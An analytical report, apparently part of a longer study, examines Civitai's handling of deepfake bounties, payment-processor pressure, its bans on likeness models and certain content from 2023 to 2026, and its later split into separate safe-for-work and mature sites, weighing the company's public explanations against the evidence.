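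OctoML's decision to leave carries some weight because its staff had seen the images its servers were producing. But they had raised concerns internally before the article appeared, and the company left only afterwards, so publicity may have influenced the decision as much as the images did.

The new safeguards did not satisfy outside experts either. Fortune (2023) reported on December 20 that David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had singled out Civitai for lacking adequate measures against making images of children. Thiel wanted legitimate sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download. Civitai's filters did not affect downloads, so they would not have addressed his objection.

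### What people requested through bounties

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 public bounties dated from October 15, 2023 to January 30, 2025. They classed a bounty as NSFW if any of its sample images was rated R or above, or if its text included a request for explicit material. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search the bounties for requests involving real people, and a researcher checked each one it found.

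They confirmed 323 such requests, or 6.7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 were openly explicit. Mature requests in general made up 48% of all bounties, and more than half of each week's new ones from September 2024 on.

Some of this evidence supports Maier. More than nine in ten bounties did not target a real person, and the sums were small, averaging about $6 for mature requests and $5 for the rest. Recorded payments totaled roughly $27,000, although some requesters also paid people outside the system. The most active fifth of those who requested likenesses posted 56% of those requests, slightly more than the share posted by the most active fifth for other bounties. This is some evidence of a committed minority, but the difference is too small to blame the problem on a handful of users.

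The low number of explicit requests is weak evidence of limited harm, because a requester did not need to mention sex. MIT Technology Review reported in 2026 that 86% of the deepfake requests sought LoRAs and nearly 92% ended in an award. Among all bounties, the figures were 62% and 84%. Deepfake requesters were thus more likely than others to ask for a reusable tool, and they usually got one. Because entries were private, outsiders could not see what the winner had supplied or how the requester used it.

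Civitai did place a notice on many of these bounties, stating that it allowed only work-safe, non-commercial images of the person and explaining how that person could request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the non-explicit likeness requests but only 58% of the explicit ones. The second figure is based on only 24 bounties, ten of which lacked the notice. More seriously, all 24 were still online when the researchers collected them, although Civitai's rules prohibited the content these bounties requested.

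Consent was hard to check. In three bounties, the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the pictures showed his wife. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm this.

In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people. By the company's account, payment processors made their first demands five months later, so it tightened at least one important rule without that pressure. Ghosh and colleagues report that bounty requests depicting real people continued after the ban and that some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They do not give separate counts for the months before and after, so their study cannot show how much the ban reduced new requests.

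## How Civitai explained the payment cutoff and its new rules

Civitai attributed most of its 2025 restrictions to payment processors, legislators and a model supplier. It explained them mainly in company statements, but Maier gave one explanation under his own name, in remarks that LA Weekly published around the time the company lost card payments in May.

### Why the company depended on card payments

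A customer's bank issues a payment card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules, and a processor collects the money for the merchant through a partner bank. When a merchant breaks the network's rules, the network can fine the partner bank, which usually passes the fine on to the processor or the merchant. Many processors therefore avoid whole categories of lawful business. Specialists called high-risk processors accept some of these categories but charge higher fees.

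In its transparency report for 2024, Civitai put its revenue from on-site generation at $1.7 million, or 80% of the total. Training LoRAs brought in $300,600. Advertising, which Civitai ran only beside "ad-safe" content, earned $24,600. Almost all the revenue apart from advertising came from users spending Yellow Buzz, the kind bought with real money, so Civitai would have had almost no income if it could not sell Buzz.

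Civitai was already losing money. The items in the report add up to about $2.1 million of income and $5.3 million of spending, half of it on salaries. At a loss of $3.2 million a year, the $5.1 million raised in Andreessen Horowitz's round would last about 19 months. Generation and training earned more than the $1.2 million the company spent on graphics processors, so they helped pay for the rest of the business. Losing customers for these services would have widened the loss, even after the savings on computing.

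Removing adult content would have threatened the same income. In Wagner and Cetinić's data, about four in five images posted in December 2024 had a rating above PG. Posted images don't exactly match what customers paid to generate, but the company had good reason to fear that many customers would leave.

### The April bans and the May cutoff

In April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. It also stopped paying creators for likeness content and made that content harder to find. 404 Media attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors. Civitai confirmed this in November in *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), saying it had added several content categories in April "to meet the needs of payment processors".

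In the November post, Civitai also explained how it could act so quickly. At the start of 2025, its filter matched requests against text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, and every new rule needed a programmer. In March, the company began checking generated images with a model that interprets pictures as well as text. Its policy staff could then write a rule, test it on hundreds of images and put it into use within hours. Civitai estimated that the April categories would have taken weeks under the old system. The site was already more than two years old, so a delay of weeks does not explain why it had allowed this content until payment processors objected.

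Civitai lost its card processor despite the bans. Its post *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), dated May 20, told users that card payments would stop that Friday. According to an update, the processor left a day early, on May 22, without warning. Civitai said that some payment companies treated AI image sites as high risk, especially those with mature content, "even when it's legal and moderated". It added: "That policy choice, not anything users did, forced the cutoff."

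Maier gave LA Weekly a similar explanation, saying the provider had "recently informed us" that it did not want to support platforms allowing explicit AI content. He said Civitai was bringing in a specialist processor "rather than remove that category", so that service could continue "without interruption". He chose to look for another processor when the existing one objected to explicit content as a category, which is the clearest evidence of his own position in 2025.

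The May 20 post told users that credit cards would return the following month, but they did not return until October 13, nearly five months after the cutoff, and then only on Civitai Green, the site without mature content. Before the cutoff, the company had urged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz. While cards were unavailable, it tried gift cards, cryptocurrency and ZKP2P, a system for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency directly with other people.

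Users asked why the company did not reverse the April bans, since the bans had failed to satisfy the processor. Civitai replied that specialist processors had required the changes before they would begin discussions, and that reversing them would "immediately close the door" to future card payments.

### The ban on real people

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated May 22, announced the removal of every model and image depicting a real person. The ban covered both celebrities and private individuals, and it included content rated PG. It also applied to fan art of a fictional character if the picture showed the actor who played him, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones.

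Civitai gave two explanations for the ban in its post. Near the top, it called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the work that week. Under the heading "Why Now?", it instead cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act, and concluded that "we have to comply".

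Neither law required this ban. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic computer-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a process for doing so. The Act defines intimate images by nudity and sexual conduct, so a portrait of a clothed actor does not qualify. The removal requirement also does not cover a LoRA, which is a file of model weights, not an image.

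The EU AI Act, as it stood in May 2025, dealt with deepfakes mainly through disclosure. From August 2026, anyone using an AI system to make one would have to disclose that the content was artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic or satirical work. The rule did not require hosts to delete non-sexual likenesses.

Civitai could have made a better legal argument by citing Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Since July 2024, that law has allowed people to sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness without permission. This plausibly covers a LoRA trained on one actor, whatever the content rating of its images. The Take It Down Act also gave Civitai a practical reason to act, since hosting fewer likeness models would mean fewer urgent removal requests. But "we have to comply" overstated what the cited laws required, and only the payment processors'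 requirement explains why the deadline fell that week.

The likeness ban also weakens the assurance that users had done nothing to cause the cutoff. Civitai may have described its former processor's reasons correctly, but within two days it told users that potential new processors would not continue talks while some user-uploaded models stayed on the site.

Including PG material in the ban had some technical justification, since users could combine a PG-rated likeness model with one that draws nudity. This reasoning does not apply to finished PG pictures, which Civitai could have kept while deleting the models that made them.

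In explaining the ban, the company referred to "the value of likeness content" and did not admit that hosting likeness models had been wrong. It said it was working with others on standards for verifying consent, which might allow "compliant likeness models" to return. The changelogs that Releasebot collected from August to November 2026 contain no announcement of their return.

### The British block and Stability AI's terms

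Two decisions that had little to do with card payments followed in July. In *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, Slashdot user Shakes Fist reproduced an announcement that British users would lose access at 11:59 p.m. UTC on July 24, when it was already July 25 in Britain. White & Case's *UK Online Safety Act* gives July 25 as the date the act's first codes of practice for protecting children took effect.

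The forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository* preserves the notice Civitai showed British visitors. The company cited "biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments, and personal liability for staff", and said it could not feasibly comply. The list is partly accurate. The Online Safety Act requires risk assessments, and sites with pornography need highly effective age checks. But Ofcom, the regulator, accepts several non-biometric methods, including credit card checks, and personal liability falls on senior managers only in certain circumstances. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The £18 million alone was more than ten times Civitai's 2024 income, so leaving the country was understandable for a company already losing money.

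The second decision concerned Stability AI's new ban on sexually explicit images. Civitai withdrew Stability's core models from on-site generation and removed images rated R or above that people had made with them. It also stopped running 563 add-ons and merged models derived from the core models, though users could still download them. Civitai said the policy affected fewer than 6,000 images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two older models that hobbyists had adapted heavily, were exempt, and Civitai continued to allow mature images from both.

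### The January ultimatum

Civitai gave a longer account of the payment dispute on October 13, in the post announcing the new version of Civitai Green. The unnamed writer said that processors had given the company an ultimatum in January: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." According to the writer, the processors had not asked Civitai to "moderate better" or reduce the amount of NSFW content, and the company had since talked to every high-risk processor "who would listen".

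Civitai had not mentioned January in either of its May posts. Maier did tell LA Weekly the main point, that the provider objected to all explicit AI content, but he described this as recent news. His statement and the October post may refer to different companies, since he said "current provider" and the post said "payment processors". If the same processor had delivered both messages, "recently" was misleading. Neither statement names a processor, so outsiders cannot tell whether they refer to the same one.

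The missing date mattered to customers because on May 20 the company was asking them to buy a year's membership and telling them that card payments would return within weeks. Someone deciding whether to buy would have wanted to know that processors had been demanding for four months that Civitai remove all adult content.

Civitai's April bans on incest and a few fetishes could not have satisfied the ultimatum to remove all adult content. They make more sense as an attempt to win over specialist payment processors while refusing that demand, which is how Civitai described them on May 20.

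To show the cost of its refusal, Civitai said the number of people buying Buzz fell 53% between April and September. Losing card payments was probably the main cause, but the likeness ban and the British block also came during that period. The company did not report how much each buyer spent, so revenue may have fallen by a larger or smaller percentage.

The company also changed its account of how it regained card payments. In October it said that its safety measures were strong, but that processors were nervous because of "the very nature of open AI model sharing". In November Civitai credited those measures for its agreement with Stripe, which handles cards on Civitai Green. It called its moderation system "a competitive advantage", because partners could see how much control the company had.

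Both explanations can be true. Stripe agreed to handle payments for a site without mature content, which is roughly what processors had demanded in January. Good moderation would help Civitai show that it could keep that content out, but moderation had not been enough to get any processor to handle card payments for the site that allowed mature content.

### Censorship, late enforcement and business risk

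Civitai's strongest complaint is that private companies restricted lawful expression without a public process. The April bans applied to invented characters as well as real people, and artists have no vote on a card network's rules and usually no appeal. The pressure also extended beyond sites for AI images. In September 2026, *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reported that the Japanese service, where fans support artists, had suspended sexual and violent fiction, including some posts that were years old, over "concerns raised by payment processors".

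404 Media shares part of that complaint. Its article *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, written after the game shop Itch.io hid much of its adult catalogue from search, says payment processors have long discriminated against sexual content and sex work. But it distinguishes games with disturbing themes, which harmed no specific person, from Civitai models that people had used to make sexual images of real individuals.

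That distinction supports 404 Media's view that Civitai acted late and under duress. The site introduced new filters in December 2023 only after leaked messages from its computing supplier became public. It had hosted likeness models since its first months and deleted them when payment companies made their removal a condition of further talks. The bounty ban of August 2024 suggests that Civitai sometimes acted without pressure, but it also shows that the company had recognised the problem with requests for real people nine months before it stopped hosting the models.

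The processors had reasons to be cautious. In 2022 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Visa to proceed over its dealings with MindGeek, then the owner of Pornhub. Since 2021 Mastercard has required the banks of adult sites to ensure that the sites document the age and consent of the people depicted. Civitai could not have produced such documents for thousands of models of celebrities. This risk explains why a processor would insist on removing likeness models. It is a much weaker explanation for a ban on drawings of diapers, where the motive was more likely reputation.

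Processors had not applied their rules consistently either. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe did business with Civitai while Stripe's published policy prohibited "adult content and services". When processors refused to support explicit content in 2025, they may therefore have been enforcing old rules late, much as Civitai did with its own.

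The censorship argument is strongest for the April bans on fictional material and weakest for likeness models, which could harm people who had never agreed to be depicted. In its announcements, Civitai treated both restrictions as losses of creative freedom imposed from outside.

### What happened after the likeness ban

404 Media called the likeness ban a "major blow" to the making of nonconsensual AI pornography but acknowledged that the effect might be temporary. Earlier in May, users had begun organising on Discord to save the models when they saw that payment processors were forcing changes. Civitai left files available to their uploaders for a short time, which gave users longer to save them.

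404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that many of the models ended up on Hugging Face. That number is about one-seventh of the nearly 35,000 likeness models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Nobody knows how many others people kept on their own disks or shared privately. A model on Hugging Face is harder for a casual user to find than it was in Civitai's illustrated catalogue.

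Tensor.Art, a rival site and an obvious alternative, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and depictions of celebrities under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The ban and similar restrictions elsewhere made the models less convenient to obtain but did not erase them.

The effect on Civitai's ordinary users is harder to measure. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a user's analysis posted on the site, found that people published 12% fewer generated images in the first four days of July than they had, on average, in the first four days of each month from March to June. The user blamed the April policy changes. But four days is a short sample, one of them was a US public holiday, and Civitai had also lost card payments by then.

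### From "freedom-first" to civitai.red

In the October post, Civitai called civitai.com its "freedom-first platform" and said this "hasn't changed and won't change". But in the same post it barred users there from spending free Blue Buzz on mature images. Civitai gave processor requirements as one reason, and said the change would also deter people who used free credits to test its filters. It told users who made only mature images that "the alternative was no Civitai at all".

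The company's longer-term answer was deCivitai, a plan for thousands of communities to run their own versions of the site under their own rules, connected by open protocols. Civitai wanted to ensure that no payment processor or government could shut down creative AI. If the plan worked, a processor could cut off one community without stopping the others. But a ban on likeness models would apply only in communities that adopted it, and someone who wanted a model of themselves removed might have to ask many operators instead of one. deCivitai does not appear in Releasebot's changelogs from August to November 2026.

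Civitai kept its promise about civitai.com for about six months. In April 2026 it made that domain, its main address, the safe-for-work site and moved mature content to civitai.red. *6 Sites Like Civitai*, a guide to alternatives on the blog TechTactician, attributes the split largely to pressure from mainstream payment processors. Civitai still had a place for adult content, as Maier had said in May 2025 that it would.

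By autumn 2026 the two sites shared models, reviews and download counts but had different rules and currencies. Civitai had exempted training from the Blue Buzz restriction in October 2025 because it regarded training as safe-for-work. But a year later, according to Releasebot, non-members had to pay in Yellow Buzz if their training data included mature images.

Civitai also loosened a few rules on civitai.red in September 2026. It limited its ban on flatulence to sexual content and dropped its rule on sexual content involving mind-altered states, but still prohibited non-consent and drugs in sexual content. It kept the ban on incest and specified that it covers human and humanoid characters. Civitai had introduced the incest ban to satisfy payment processors, and now applies it on civitai.red, which accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni.
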